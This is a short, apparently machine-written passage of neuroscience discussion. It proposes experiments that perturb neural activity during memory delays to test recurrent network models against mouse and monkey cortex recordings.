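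The strongest signal in a network's activity may not be the one that determines its choice. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce a choice signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task, then briefly pushed the networks' activity during the delay. In networks trained to keep their activity low, pushes along directions in which activity varied little often reversed the choice. Other researchers have found that such directions also have an unexpectedly large influence in the mouse motor cortex. The networks that best matched the mice were trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity.

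Tafazoli and colleagues' three tasks would suit a test of this kind in monkeys. If both colour tasks use the shared colour code, pushing prefrontal activity towards "red" should favour the upper-right target in C2 and the lower-right target in C1. It should have little effect in S1, where only shape matters. If it also favours the lower-right target in S1, the push probably affects a signal for rightward movement instead of colour. Equally strong pushes in other directions, including some in which activity varies little, would show whether the effect is specific to the shared code.

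Researchers could test the dynamics by briefly pushing neural activity away from its current state during a memory delay. In a ring attractor, a push along the ring should permanently change the remembered direction, while the effect of a push off the ring should fade. In a circuit that relies on amplification, the effects of some small pushes should grow, and they should depend on when the push occurs. Researchers could first apply the same pushes to competing model networks to predict the results under each one. The experiment would require controlling many individual neurons at once while keeping their activity within its natural range.

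Changing the task is easier. Huang and colleagues doubled the delay in a task that required comparing two stimuli. Networks that had performed about equally well in training then made errors of different sizes. Testing monkeys with the same longer delay could rule out networks whose memory fails differently from the monkeys'.
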